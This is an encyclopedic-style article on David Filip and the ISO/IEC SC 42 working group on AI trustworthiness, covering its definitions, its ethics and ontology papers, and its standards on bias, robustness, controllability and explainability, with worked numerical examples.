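# David Filip and the ISO/IEC standards on AI trustworthiness

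## Filip's career, his working group and its definition of trustworthiness, 2004 to 2020

David Filip is a standards specialist who leads the international working group on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI). The group belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two organisations in Geneva that publish voluntary technical standards. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has an AI subcommittee, SC 42, and Filip's group is its Working Group 3 (WG 3). He has been the group's convenor since October 2018, which means he runs it and seeks consensus in it. He came to the post through Ireland's national standards body, NSAI.

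WG 3's first publication, a 2020 survey, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Filip did not edit that survey. His own public record is small, and other people edited most of his group's publications, whose text experts from many countries agreed on.

### Career and offices

Filip received a doctorate in analytic philosophy from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic in 2004. He also holds master's degrees in philosophy, art history, theory of art and German philology. Before 2011 he oversaw research and change projects at Moravia, a translation company. According to a speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, he later ran standardisation work at Moravia, then at the University of Limerick, and then at the ADAPT Centre, a digital-technology research institute at Trinity College Dublin. Much of that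 work concerned file formats for translation.

In January 2021 he joined the Chinese technology company Huawei as its strategist for JTC 1. ADAPT Centre has since introduced him at an event as Huawei's Senior Director of Standards and Industry Development. At least one online profile still lists him as a research fellow at ADAPT, which could mislead readers about who has employed him while he chaired the meetings. He was still at ADAPT when the 2020 survey came out, but he was working for Huawei during almost everything that followed.

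According to the committee history kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), Filip led a study group on trustworthiness from 2018, then WG 3, and was reconfirmed as its convenor in October 2021. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) include his appointment for his current term, 2025 to 2027, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists him as an officer. While convenor, he has also held other JTC 1 posts, including convenor of an advisory group on open source software.

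### How SC 42 and WG 3 work

Countries join ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 through their national bodies, the organisations that represent them in ISO or IEC, which send experts and cast votes. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. In *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, a 2021 book chapter, Lewis, Filip and Pandit stress that governments typically give national bodies a mandate to represent more of society than industry alone, and contrast this with standards consortia run by companies. The contrast holds for the mandate but is weaker for the experts, who can work for companies, as Filip does.

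Experts draft the documents in working groups. SC 42 has five of its own, plus several that it shares with other committees, and each document has a separate editor. The convenor's power is therefore limited, as the October 2024 plenary in Versailles showed. WG 3 had held 41 teleconferences since the April plenary, according to Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024), and it arrived planning to recommend votes on five new projects. By the end of the week, three of them, including one on watermarking, were marked as needing more work. The plenary agreed to put the other two to a ballot, though Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to one (on assessing reliability) and Germany and the United Kingdom to the other (a template for documenting ethical implications).

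Consensus in this system thus requires less than unanimity. When SC 42 asked its members whether to start a project on the risks of generative AI, 23 voted yes, 6 voted no and 11 abstained. Filip reported the result as a 79.3% mandate, a figure that excludes the abstentions.

The groups produce three main types of document. A technical report surveys a field and contains no requirements. A technical specification sets provisional requirements for areas where industry wants rules but research is still developing. An international standard sets firm requirements. According to Lewis and colleagues, national bodies approve a technical specification in a single round, but an international standard must pass two stages, either of which the committee can repeat. They add that a technical specification must become an international standard within three years of publication or lapse. As of 2021, they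 thought few areas of AI were mature enough for an international standard, and WG 3 had only three in progress.

The types also differ in how they begin. National bodies first vote on a proposed specification or standard, in a ballot that runs for twelve weeks in the Versailles resolutions. But the plenary can add a technical report to a group's programme by resolution, as it did at Versailles for a report on data profiles, over an objection from France.

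### From study group to first report

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. It set up one working group and three study groups, and Filip became convenor of the study group on trustworthiness. The delegates also asked ISO's management board to lift the exclusion of "societal concerns" from the subcommittee's programme of work, and the board did so.

The study group lasted about six months and delivered a report on robustness, which SC 42 accepted at its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018. At the same meeting, SC 42 created WG 3 and assigned it three technical reports: one on bias, one on the robustness of neural networks and one surveying trustworthiness as a whole. Orit Levin, from the United States, became editor of the survey. SC 42 also decided that work on societal concerns would go through WG 3 and the group on use cases "for now", so the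 trustworthiness experts took on ethics as well as engineering. Lewis and colleagues describe the resulting approach, in which SC 42 works on the broader notion of trustworthiness instead of treating AI ethics directly as a matter for norms.

The survey went to ballot in April 2019, and ISO and IEC published it in May 2020 as a 43-page technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028.

### What the 2020 report contains

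The definition of trustworthiness in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) uses two other terms from the same glossary. A stakeholder is any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected. Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. The glossary defines trust separately, as the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system will behave as intended. People can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that has passed every test.

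A note to the definition gives twelve examples of trustworthiness characteristics, the properties that contribute to trustworthiness. The note does not group them, but they differ in kind. Reliability, availability, resilience, security, integrity and authenticity are technical properties that engineers can test. Privacy, safety and usability depend on the people a system affects. Accountability and transparency also concern how an organisation governs itself, which is why another note extends trustworthiness to organisations. The twelfth characteristic is quality, which raises some problems discussed below. Which characteristics apply and need verification depends on the sector, product and technology.

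Most of the report is a catalogue of what can go wrong and what might help. Some of the threats are attacks particular to machine learning:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from;
- adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model misreads it;
- model stealing, in which someone copies a model without permission.

Privacy can suffer when developers collect or process data and when outsiders query the finished model. Bias, unpredictable behaviour, opaque reasoning, poor specifications, software defects and hardware faults are problems that can arise without an attacker. A short passage covers the misuse of systems that realistically imitate human behaviour, a subject that looked more marginal in 2020 than it does now.

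The other half of the report covers mitigations, including transparency, explanations given before or after a system acts, points at which a human can take control, ways of reducing bias, privacy measures, functional safety and testing. The report connects the two halves through risk management, using the procedure of ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on the subject. An organisation first identifies its stakeholders and what they stand to lose. It sets top-level objectives such as fairness or security and translates them into "control objectives", each of which typically corresponds to a vulnerability or an anticipated threat. For each control objective, it picks controls from the available mitigations, and for each control, it picks a set of concrete measures, which it keeps testing and revising.

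ISO/IEC also admit that older tools do not fit AI very well. Their existing data quality model has 15 characteristics, including accuracy and completeness, but bias in the data is not among them. One stated aim of the report was to help the standards community find such gaps.

TR 24028 explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it has no scale for scoring a system and no pass mark. It also contains no requirements. The document therefore could not support a company's claim that its product is "trustworthy according to TR 24028".

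### One system, two stakeholders

For example, a hospital might buy a tool that looks for tumours in medical scans and expect it to find at least 90% of cancers, while a patient expects it to work as well on her as on anyone else. The hospital tests the tool on 1,000 scans that show cancer, 900 from a majority group and 100 from the patient's group. If the tool finds 873 of the first and 70 of the second, its overall detection rate is 94.3%, so the hospital has evidence that the tool meets its expectation. But the rate is 97% for the majority and 70% for the patient's group, so the same test shows that the tool does not meet hers. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it is trustworthy with respect to the hospital's expectation and untrustworthy with respect to the patient's.

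The example also illustrates a distinction that Lewis and colleagues draw between trustworthiness and quality, which they call "in a sense competing paradigms". Both deal with much the same properties, such as robustness, safety and transparency, but the quality approach requires stakeholders to take an explicit part in defining the requirements, as the hospital does when it writes 90% into the purchase contract. Under the trustworthiness approach, stakeholders can influence the criteria without ever stating an expectation, so the patient's expectation counts even though she had no part in the contract.

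This idea is attractive, and probably the most philosophical in the chapter, but treating quality and trustworthiness as rivals is hard to reconcile with the 2020 report, which lists quality as one of twelve characteristics of trustworthiness. A deeper problem is that the glossary defines verification as checking *specified* requirements, and an expectation nobody has stated is not yet one. Before anyone can verify it, somebody has to guess it, write it down and attach a measure to it, and the definition leaves open who should do this.

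### Whose expectations count?

TR 24028 defines stakeholder so widely that almost everyone qualifies, and their expectations will conflict. The ADAPT Centre, in an article that also mentions Filip's standards work, raises this problem for self-driving cars by asking, "Safe for whom?" Passengers may want a car to protect them first, while pedestrians want the reverse. The definition of trustworthiness doesn't rank these expectations, or exclude expectations that are too low. If users expect a chatbot to invent sources occasionally, one that demonstrably does so only occasionally would seem to qualify as trustworthy.

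Zena Assaad raises a more general worry in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, where she argues that trust is a human concept, subjective and socially defined. The ISO/IEC text, which she was not writing about, partly answers this by separating trust, which involves subjective confidence, from trustworthiness, which rests on evidence that need not be subjective. But trustworthiness in the text also depends on expectations, which are subjective too, so the difficulty remains.

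The best defence of the definition is that it is a template. It has to serve for medical scanners, cars and music recommendations, and no fixed list of whose expectations matter could suit them all, so whoever applies the definition to a particular case has to choose. This seems right but incomplete, because TR 24028 gives some indication of who will make that choice. Its account of risk management includes society at large and the environment among the stakeholders, but decisions about which risks to treat follow the organisation's own objectives and tolerance for risk. In practice, then, the developer or the deploying company decides how much the patient's unstated expectation weighs, unless a law or a more specific standard settles it first.

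The definition also leaves open who does the verifying, and ISO practice reinforces this. In 2024 WG 3 removed a mention of self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of a planned standard on AI-enhanced nudging. In his report, Filip attributed the removal to neutrality on conformity assessment, the principle that a standard should not dictate who checks compliance with it. The principle is sensible for a document that many countries will use, but it also means that "in a verifiable way" can cover anything from an independent laboratory's tests to a company's internal spreadsheet.

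### The definition beyond AI

Between December 2018 and September 2019, while WG 3 was still drafting, a separate advisory group outside SC 42, JTC 1/AG 7, collected the uses of "trustworthiness" across JTC 1 and proposed a common definition. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), this definition was almost word for word the one in TR 24028. It is unclear from that history which group used the wording first, and it would be a mistake to credit the wording to Filip personally.

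JTC 1 replaced AG 7 with a permanent body, Working Group 13, in November 2019. The group's vocabulary came out in July 2022 as a nine-page technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, edited by the Canadian François Coallier. It defines trustworthiness for systems and their associated services, together with selected characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2022). TR 24028 uses the word more broadly, applying it to data and organisations as well. The three-year limit that Lewis and colleagues describe would have fallen in July 2025. TS 5723 has since been reviewed and is still in force as a technical specification, so the limit is evidently less strict than it sounds.

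ISO/IEC 31303, *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, is being developed as a full international standard describing trustworthiness for information technology in general. By October 2026, national bodies were voting on it as a draft international standard. Its editors are Jean Cross of Australia and Patrick Bezombes of France. ISO/IEC JTC 1 gave it priority over the working group's other plans and cancelled a planned reference architecture to wait for it. The working group has also just set up a subgroup to look for gaps in vocabulary between its projects, seven years after AG 7 proposed its sentence.

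### What Filip has said himself

Filip made his fullest public statements on trustworthiness in late 2019, when ISO's magazine ISOfocus interviewed him for *It's all about trust*. "We can never guarantee user trust," he said, but he thought standards could analyse the aspects of trustworthiness one by one and recommend practices that make AI systems behave in the intended and beneficial way. He was restating, in plainer language, the glossary's distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

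In 2019 Filip's impression was that "people fear AI for the wrong reasons", namely a doomsday brought on by a malicious artificial entity. He thought it a far bigger issue that an opaque deep-learning system would make a decision that a human should have checked and didn't. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Filip's concern about missing human checks has held up better than his view that doomsday was the wrong thing to fear.

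In his other statements from those years, he kept closer to the committee's programme. The trade magazine IEC e-tech interviewed him in July 2019 for "Establishing trustworthiness is vital in our human-machine world". In a talk at the University of Limerick, probably from the same year since he treated AG 7 as still active, he explained why trustworthiness and transparency were the biggest current topics in global information-technology standards. One reason he gave was that JTC 1 had traditionally worked in separate subcommittees, 22 of which were then active, and these subjects cut across all of them. When TR 24028 appeared, he said in the ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Researchers Contribute to IEC/ISO TR that Expands Standards for AI Trustworthiness* (2020) that AI systems had to be robust, controllable and verifiable throughout their lifecycle, and he called the report the first of many that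 would help.

Verifiability has become more prominent since then. In March 2023 Filip spoke at a webinar announced in AI Standards Hub's *Enabling trustworthy AI* (2023). The agenda from BSI, the British standards body, lists his ten-minute talk as "From transparent to verifiable – Foundations for trustworthiness". In his October 2024 report to SC 42, he listed the need for standards with verifiable requirements that regulators could use as one of the key issues for WG 3.

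## From translation file formats to a shared vocabulary for AI standards, 2010 to 2021

Long before he worked on AI, Filip tried to write requirements that somebody could check. His main project in the 2010s was XLIFF, the XML Localisation Interchange File Format, which carries text between the programs that translators and their customers use. OASIS, a standards consortium, has developed the format since 2001. Filip was secretary of its XLIFF committee and one of the four editors of *XLIFF Version 2.0* (Comerford, Filip and colleagues, 2014). From 2019, he and several colleagues in Dublin worked on a similar problem in AI, where standards bodies, governments and companies were using the same words without agreeing on what they meant.

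### XLIFF and ITS 2.0

An XLIFF file keeps each sentence of the original next to its translation. *Why XLIFF and Why XLIFF 2?* (Filip, 2016) gives commercial reasons for wanting an open format. A text typically passes from a customer to an agency, then to a freelance translator and a reviser, all of whom may use different software. In 2005 the translation company SDL bought Trados, the leading maker of translation tools. Customers and some rival agencies then backed XLIFF so that at least one format would stay outside any single agency's control.

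Version 1.2, which OASIS approved in 2008, was widely used but had a serious flaw. It allowed at least two styles of tag inside a sentence and never defined which tags in one style matched which in the other. It also had no small core that every software maker had to support, so each decided for itself which parts mattered.

Suppose a printer manual contains the sentence "Press Stop before opening the lid." The button on the machine is labelled in English, so one tool tags the word "Stop" as "do not translate". A second tool reads that tag as bold type, so the translator sees an ordinary word in bold and writes "Drücken Sie Halt, bevor Sie den Deckel öffnen." The German is fine and the file opens without an error, but the printer has no button marked "Halt".

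Version 2.0 prevents this with a core that covers only what a tool needs to extract a text, translate it and put it back. Filip estimates that the core is at most a fifth of what version 1.2 contained. Every conforming tool must read the core tags the same way, including the one that protects a word from translation. Where the core offers two ways to mark the same text, it defines them as equivalent. Eight optional modules add features such as glossaries and translation suggestions. The first tool could use the glossary module to explain that "Stop" is a button. A second tool without that module would lose the explanation but would still leave the word in English.

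Later versions of XLIFF 2 can add modules without changing the core, and Filip's research page at the University of Limerick set out a plan to produce them this way. The most important addition came from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another standards body, which published the Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) 2.0 in 2013. ITS 2.0 is a vocabulary for labelling text with information about its translation, such as which words are technical terms or where a translation came from. Its editors included Filip and Dave Lewis of Trinity College Dublin, later his co-author on AI. According to Filip's *XLIFF 2 slides for AMTA Standards Workshop* (2018), ITS 2.0 became a full module in XLIFF 2.1.

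Besides shared tags, a file format needs clear rules about which program has to do what. In May 2013, Filip complained in a message archived by OASIS, *XLIFF 2.0 csprd01 comment by David Filip*, that the draft was "still too document centric" and proposed classifying the processes and the agents that carry them out. One respondent expressed doubts about the new terminology, but the committee adopted the idea. XLIFF is now also an ISO standard, and iTeh Standards' *XLIFF (XML Localization Interchange File Format)* lists extractors, enrichers, writers and mergers among the agents it defines.

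"Transparency" in a law, a technical standard and a company policy can work much like the tag around "Stop". A supplier may satisfy one meaning in good faith and fail another. Filip did not make this comparison himself, since SC 42 did not yet exist when he wrote the 2016 paper. The comparison is also limited, because for XLIFF 2.1 the committee turned its conformance rules into files that software can check automatically, and there is no such file for transparency.

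### How much did the AI principles of 2019 require?

By 2019 several international bodies had published principles for trustworthy AI. In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) asked how standards writers could use those principles. Filip was the third of four authors, with Lewis, the ethicist Linda Hogan and P. J. Wall, who studies technology in the Global South.

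They compared recommendations from the OECD, guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report from the engineers' association IEEE. They counted obligations, whereas most earlier surveys had counted topics. Using the categories in ISO's drafting rules, they classed a statement with "must" as a requirement, one with "should" as a recommendation, and one with "can" or "may" as a permission.

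| Document | Statements | Requirements | Recommendations | Permissions | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| EU expert group | 68 | 21 | 39 | 7 | 1 |
| IEEE | 43 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 1 |

The OECD's figure is unsurprising, since the OECD was advising governments and had no plans to certify anyone. The paper interprets the EU group's 21 requirements as a sign that certification or enforcement might follow, and the European Commission did propose the AI Act in April 2021. More than half of the 21 requirements concern technical robustness or accountability, while one concerns transparency and one concerns non-discrimination.

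These numbers probably overstate how much an auditor could check. ISO's rules define a requirement as something objectively verifiable, but the paper sorts statements mainly by their verbs, and a sentence can contain "must" without specifying anything measurable.

### Six roles and what they tell each other

The principles also differed on who should carry them out. IEEE distinguished the creators of AI from its operators, while the OECD's "AI actors" included users and people whom a system merely affects. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* proposes six roles, which the tumour-detecting tool from the previous section can illustrate:

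- The data provider supplies the data for creating a system, like a clinic that releases old scans.
- The AI system creator designs and trains it, like the company that makes the detector.
- The AI system operator offers a product or service that uses it, like the hospital.
- The AI user consumes that service, like the patient.
- The oversight authority supervises the others with their recognition, like a medical regulator.
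- The associate stakeholder is affected, or feels affected, without having any of the other roles.

One organisation can hold several roles. The most unusual role is the associate stakeholder. The paper's best example is a relative of someone who has given DNA to a database. The relative shares much of that DNA but never agreed to its inclusion.

The paper then identifies "interoperability reference points", places where two parties exchange information and a standard format might help. Six roles make 21 possible pairs, including pairs of parties in the same role, and the paper lists 18. It omits the links between data provider and operator, data provider and user, and creator and user, which all skip a step in the supply chain.

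The paper suggests that a system's creator and operator specify between them the limits within which its effectiveness and bias should stay. In the hospital example, the maker would have to tell the hospital before the sale that the tool works less well for the patient's group. Creators could give authorities impact assessments before a system is in use and test results afterwards. Users could share their own assessments with one another, for instance to prepare a class action.

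The authors thought SC 42 was well placed to write standards for the supply chain, where it could extend existing work on risk management and testing. They expected more difficulty with standards for oversight authorities and associate stakeholders, because governments were slow to regulate and societies disagree about values. This expectation was realistic, and it implied that the people with the least say in how a system is built would probably wait longest for standards that help them.

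### Why WG 3 turned to ISO 26000

WG 3 faced the disagreement about values in 2019, when it set up a group to document ethical and societal issues. The group had to avoid adopting any specific set of values and look for principles that could work globally. This made the three existing documents hard to use. The EU guidelines are based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and IEEE acknowledged that its principles might lean towards Western ethics.

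Lewis, Hogan and colleagues explain why appealing to human rights as neutral ground doesn't settle the matter. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Singapore's delegation criticised the UN's Universal Declaration as ethnocentric. Advocates of "Asian values" accepted that rights are universal but wanted countries to interpret them in light of their own history and culture. Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, gives relationships priority over the individual, which fits poorly with principles based on personal autonomy.

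The group therefore considered starting from ISO 26000, ISO's 2010 guidance on social responsibility. It covers 37 issues in six areas: human rights, labour practices, the environment, fair operating practices, consumer issues and community involvement. The choice of these areas reflects particular values, but ISO had already accepted the guidance, so the experts could use it without reopening the argument about whose ethics to follow.

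It was also useful as a checklist. The paper mapped the statements from the three documents onto the 37 issues, sometimes assigning one statement to several. It recorded 86 matches for human rights and 54 for consumer issues, but only 10 for labour practices and 4 for fair operating practices. All 4 came from the EU guidelines. None of the three documents had a statement on fair competition, corruption or conditions of work.

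The paper describes these gaps as worrying, because people fear that AI will disrupt jobs and a few multinationals dominate its development. It also notes that the most popular principles, such as privacy and transparency, are those that suit technical solutions. ISO 26000's list of main areas, written years before the AI boom, thus revealed subjects that AI specialists had neglected. By 2021 the draft of WG 3's technical report on ethics included a mapping from those areas to AI risks and ways of treating them.

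### An ontology for comparing rules

The 2020 paper dealt with three documents. By February 2021 a Council of Europe tracker listed more than 450 AI initiatives, and SC 42 alone had 23 documents in progress. In their 2021 chapter, Lewis and colleagues warned that competing standards, laws and company practices could undermine the trust they were supposed to build.

They proposed mapping the concepts in such documents onto one another, and listed seven uses for this:

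- checking that standards in one family are consistent;
- comparing standards from different bodies;
- finding out how far a standard covers the requirements of a law;
- checking a company's policies against a standard;
- checking a company's policies against a law;
- comparing proposed laws, or successive drafts of one law;
- comparing the policies of different companies.

Comparing standards with laws has since become the most pressing of these, because following certain European standards can give a company a presumption of conformity with the law.

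The authors used an ontology, which in computing is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. They considered the Basic Formal Ontology, a very general model that ISO and IEC were standardising, but judged that it needs central control to keep its use consistent. No central authority governs the regulators, companies and standards bodies whose texts they hoped to compare. They borrowed one distinction from the Basic Formal Ontology, between things that persist and things that happen, and took most of the rest from PROV-O, a W3C standard for recording where data comes from.

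The model has three basic classes. An Entity is a thing, real or conceptual, such as a dataset or a risk plan. An Activity takes place over time and acts on entities. An Agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. An activity *uses* one entity and *generates* another, so the output of one activity can be the input to the next. The relation *associatedWith* connects an activity to an agent, *attributedTo* connects an entity to an agent, and *actsOnBehalfOf* records delegation between agents. The model adds *partOf*, for activities inside larger ones, and relations for directing, evaluating, monitoring and controlling an activity.

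They did not build the model on characteristics such as fairness or transparency, many of which they considered poorly defined for AI. It is easier to show that two documents both require a risk plan than to show that they mean the same thing by fairness. The approach resembles Filip's 2013 proposal to classify processes and agents in XLIFF, but the paper credits PROV-O, so there is no good reason to treat it as his personal contribution.

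### Monitoring an AI system

To test the model, the authors used ISO's template for management-system standards, which describe how an organisation sets policies, carries them out and checks the results. SC 42 had started work on such a standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2020. The authors drew 17 activities and 21 entities from the template and linked them to activities in other SC 42 drafts.

One of the linked activities is "Monitor AI system", from a draft standard on AI terminology. At the hospital, this could mean checking the tumour detector's results every month. The chapter's tables place it inside two larger activities, the operation and monitoring stage of the system's life cycle and the management system's aimsA13, "Monitor, measure, analyse and evaluate AI".

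The tables also list the inputs to aimsA13, including the organisation's AI policy, its risk management plan and its stakeholders' requirements. The outputs of aimsA13 are an evaluation plan and evaluation results. Internal auditors use these in aimsA14, and top management uses the auditors' findings in aimsA15. The tables therefore show how information about a fall in the detection rate would get from the radiology department to the hospital's directors.

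The stakeholders' requirements come from aimsA2, where the organisation works out what its stakeholders need and expect. If nobody records the patient's unstated expectation there, the monthly check can leave it out.

The mapping showed that SC 42's documents were broadly consistent with the management-system template but concentrated on different parts of it. The big data reference architecture, for instance, had activities that matched auditing and setting objectives, but SC 42 had no general practice for ensuring that its other standards covered all 17 activities. It had also not yet described in detail what different stakeholders do. The paper accepts that partial coverage might suit an individual project. These findings are modest, and careful readers of the drafts might have reached them without an ontology. The method would be more valuable with hundreds of documents than with a handful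 from one committee.

### Taxonomy or ontology?

Olszewska (2022) objected in *Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* that the 2021 model is "actually a taxonomy, without any axiomatization or implementation". A taxonomy sorts things into classes. A full ontology also relates those classes to one another and includes axioms, which are formal rules from which software can draw conclusions.

This criticism is half right. The chapter presents its model in prose, a diagram and tables, and leaves a public, machine-readable mapping for future work. But Olszewska describes only a passage that sorts trustworthiness characteristics into technical, stakeholder-related and governance-related groups. She does not discuss the core of Entity, Activity and Agent, whose relations make the model more than a taxonomy.

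Her stricter alternative uses a language that software can process to define a trustworthy system as one that is dependable and transparent, but it then needs a threshold for each measure. Her example for an image-recognition system is 90% accuracy. To count as trustworthy over time, the system must also perform at least as well at each stage as at the one before, so one whose accuracy dropped from 99% to 98% would fail. Lewis and colleagues wanted something much looser. They called their model "minimal" because they hoped that many people, without specialist training or a central authority, could apply it to their own documents.

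Filip's co-authors continued the work without him. In 2022 Lewis, Pandit and Delaram Golpayegani used the ontology to compare the draft ISO/IEC 42001, an EU self-assessment list and the proposed AI Act. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis then built a successor called TAIR, described in *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards* (2024). They broke the AI Act's obligations on providers into 118 requirements and linked them, where relevant, to the Act's 46 defined concepts. They also extracted 23 other terms that might be matched with definitions elsewhere. Users can search the result online, which addresses the complaint about implementation. An automatic check found only minor faults in TAIR's design, but it could not test whether the authors had interpreted the law correctly.

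Copyright is harder to overcome. ADAPT Centre's *The Trustworthy AI Requirements (TAIR) Ontology* offers a restricted version that omits descriptions of requirements from copyrighted documents. The AI standards that Filip now helps to produce are harder to share than XLIFF, which anyone can read for free on the OASIS website. He praised that openness at length in 2016.

*Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) proposes a language that links what each component of a system does to the principles it supports or endangers. For example, a recommender may give consistent results but reduce diversity by favouring popular items. The position paper gives an initial design.

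*An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) presents a working ontology, with 19 classes and 192 individual items, that connects Australia's AI ethics principles with the EU guidelines. The ontology has had no external validation yet. Pileggi declares the two texts' principles of fairness equivalent, and does the same for accountability, which is a principle in one and a requirement in the other. He acknowledges that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies. The XLIFF committee could decide that two tags were equivalent because it controlled both, but nobody has that authority over what Australia and the EU mean by fairness.

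## What the working group produced on bias, robustness, control and explanation, 2018 to 2026

By October 2024, WG 3 had published ten documents. In his convenor's report that month, Filip credited them to nine editors, not including himself.

The working group usually surveys a subject in a technical report, then proposes a specification or a full standard on what to do about it. It did this for bias and robustness. Controllability and explainability had no separate survey, though the 2020 overview of trustworthiness had touched on both. The starting dates below are those ISO/IEC JTC 1 recorded for the plenaries where SC 42 approved each project or agreed to ballot it.

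| Document | Editor | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24027, bias survey | Jutta Williams (US), then Adam Leon Smith (UK) | October 2018 | Published 2021 |
| TS 12791, treatment of bias | Adam Leon Smith (UK) | October 2021 | Published October 2024 |
| TR 24029-1, robustness overview | Arnault Ioualalen (France) | October 2018 | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2, formal methods | Arnault Ioualalen (France) | October 2019 | Published August 2023 |
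| 24029-3, statistical methods | Arnault Ioualalen (France) | April 2023 | Draft standard, voting closed by June 2026 |
| TS 8200, controllability | Xiaoqi Cao (China) | Spring 2021 | Published April 2024 |
| 42105, human oversight | Takashi Egawa (Japan) | April 2023 | Draft standard, ballot opened November 2025 |
| TS 6254, explainability | Jaeho Lee (Korea) | October 2020 | Published September 2025 |

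### Bias

The 2020 overview defined bias as favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others. A year later TR 24027 defined it as a systematic difference in treatment, and SC 42's terminology standard adopted that definition. The newer definition is neutral. A tumour detector has to treat scans with tumours differently from scans without them, so the later documents use "unwanted" bias for the kind that needs correcting. Both definitions appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, an online table that the group's planners kept around 2022.

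TR 24027 covers the sources of unwanted bias, such as people's habits of thought, unrepresentative data and engineers' design choices. According to the abstract from iTeh Standards, it also describes ways of measuring bias and applies to every phase of a system's life. The measures can conflict. Equality of opportunity compares how often a system finds the positive cases in each group. The hospital's tumour detector from the first section fails this test because it misses more cancers in the patient's group. Demographic parity compares how often a system flags people in each group, correctly or not. Suppose that 10% of the scans from one group show cancer and 5% of those from another. A perfect detector would flag exactly those scans, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity but violate demographic parity. The hospital would therefore have to choose between the two measures, which a survey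 doesn't need to do.

Adam Leon Smith, who took over the survey in April 2019, also edited its successor, TS 12791. When the group proposed it, no international standard set out the steps for treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC, 2024). The specification describes techniques for every stage of a system's life. In the hospital's case, common techniques would include collecting more scans from the patient's group, giving existing ones more weight in training, or lowering the score at which the tool flags a scan from that group. The last is probably the cheapest. It would find more cancers, but it would also send more healthy patients for further tests.

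National bodies voted on the final draft for a second time between June and September 2024. Filip reported 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions.

TS 12791 applies to classification, where a system assigns things to categories, and regression, where it predicts a number. It covers tumour detection and credit scoring, but not a chatbot's tendency to describe nurses as women. SC 42 agreed to ballot the project about a year before ChatGPT's release, and the specification came out almost two years after it.

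### Robustness

WG 3's documents define robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No system could do this literally, so in practice people have to choose which circumstances count and how to check them. TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) sorts the methods into three classes. Statistical methods measure performance over many test cases, formal methods prove properties over a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on experience such as field trials. SC 42 first planned to publish this overview in August 2019, then postponed it to May 2020 and missed that date by more than nine months.

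The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods and is the group's most mathematical text on the subject. These methods can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO/IEC, 2023). All three outcomes can be shown with an invented example that is not from the standard and is far smaller than any real neural network.

Suppose a system computes the score 2a − b from two inputs and accepts a case if the score is above 0.5. At a = b = 1 the score is 1, so the system accepts. If measurement error can shift each input by up to 0.1 in either direction, the score can range from 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 to 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The score always stays above 0.5, which proves that no error of this size can change the decision.

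If each input can move by 0.2, then a = 0.8 and b = 1.2 give a score of 0.4, which is a counterexample. Ordinary testing could easily miss such counterexamples. Only about 1.6% of the inputs in this range give a score below 0.5, so a test with 20 random inputs would miss them all about 73% of the time.

Verification tools take shortcuts to handle large networks, and these can make a result inconclusive. If the inputs can move by 0.15, the true range of the score is 0.55 to 1.45, and the decision is safe. The score also equals 1.5(a − b) + 0.5(a + b). A tool that treats the two brackets as independent, although they contain the same a and b, gets a range of −0.45 to 0.45 for the first term and 0.85 to 1.15 for the second. The sum then ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, which includes scores below 0.5, so the result is inconclusive even though the system is robust.

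The standard's chapter on assessing robustness begins with the "domain", the permitted range of inputs. The contents list in ISO/IEC (2023) then gives four properties to check. The example is about stability, meaning the decision stays the same across the domain. Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves, and relevance concerns how much each input contributes to it. Reachability applies to systems that act in many steps, such as a drone that must never end up in a forbidden area.

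The result depends on the choice of domain, since the same system can pass at 0.1 and fail at 0.2. For images, a small change in the brightness of each pixel is a natural choice. There is no obvious way to change a sentence by 0.1, so this approach is hard to apply to language models.

Arnault Ioualalen has edited the whole series. According to his biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June*, he co-founded and runs Numalis, a company in Montpellier that makes software for validating AI with formal methods. This expertise makes him well qualified to edit the standard, but his company would benefit if customers started asking for formal proofs. The national bodies' votes are the main check on such interests.

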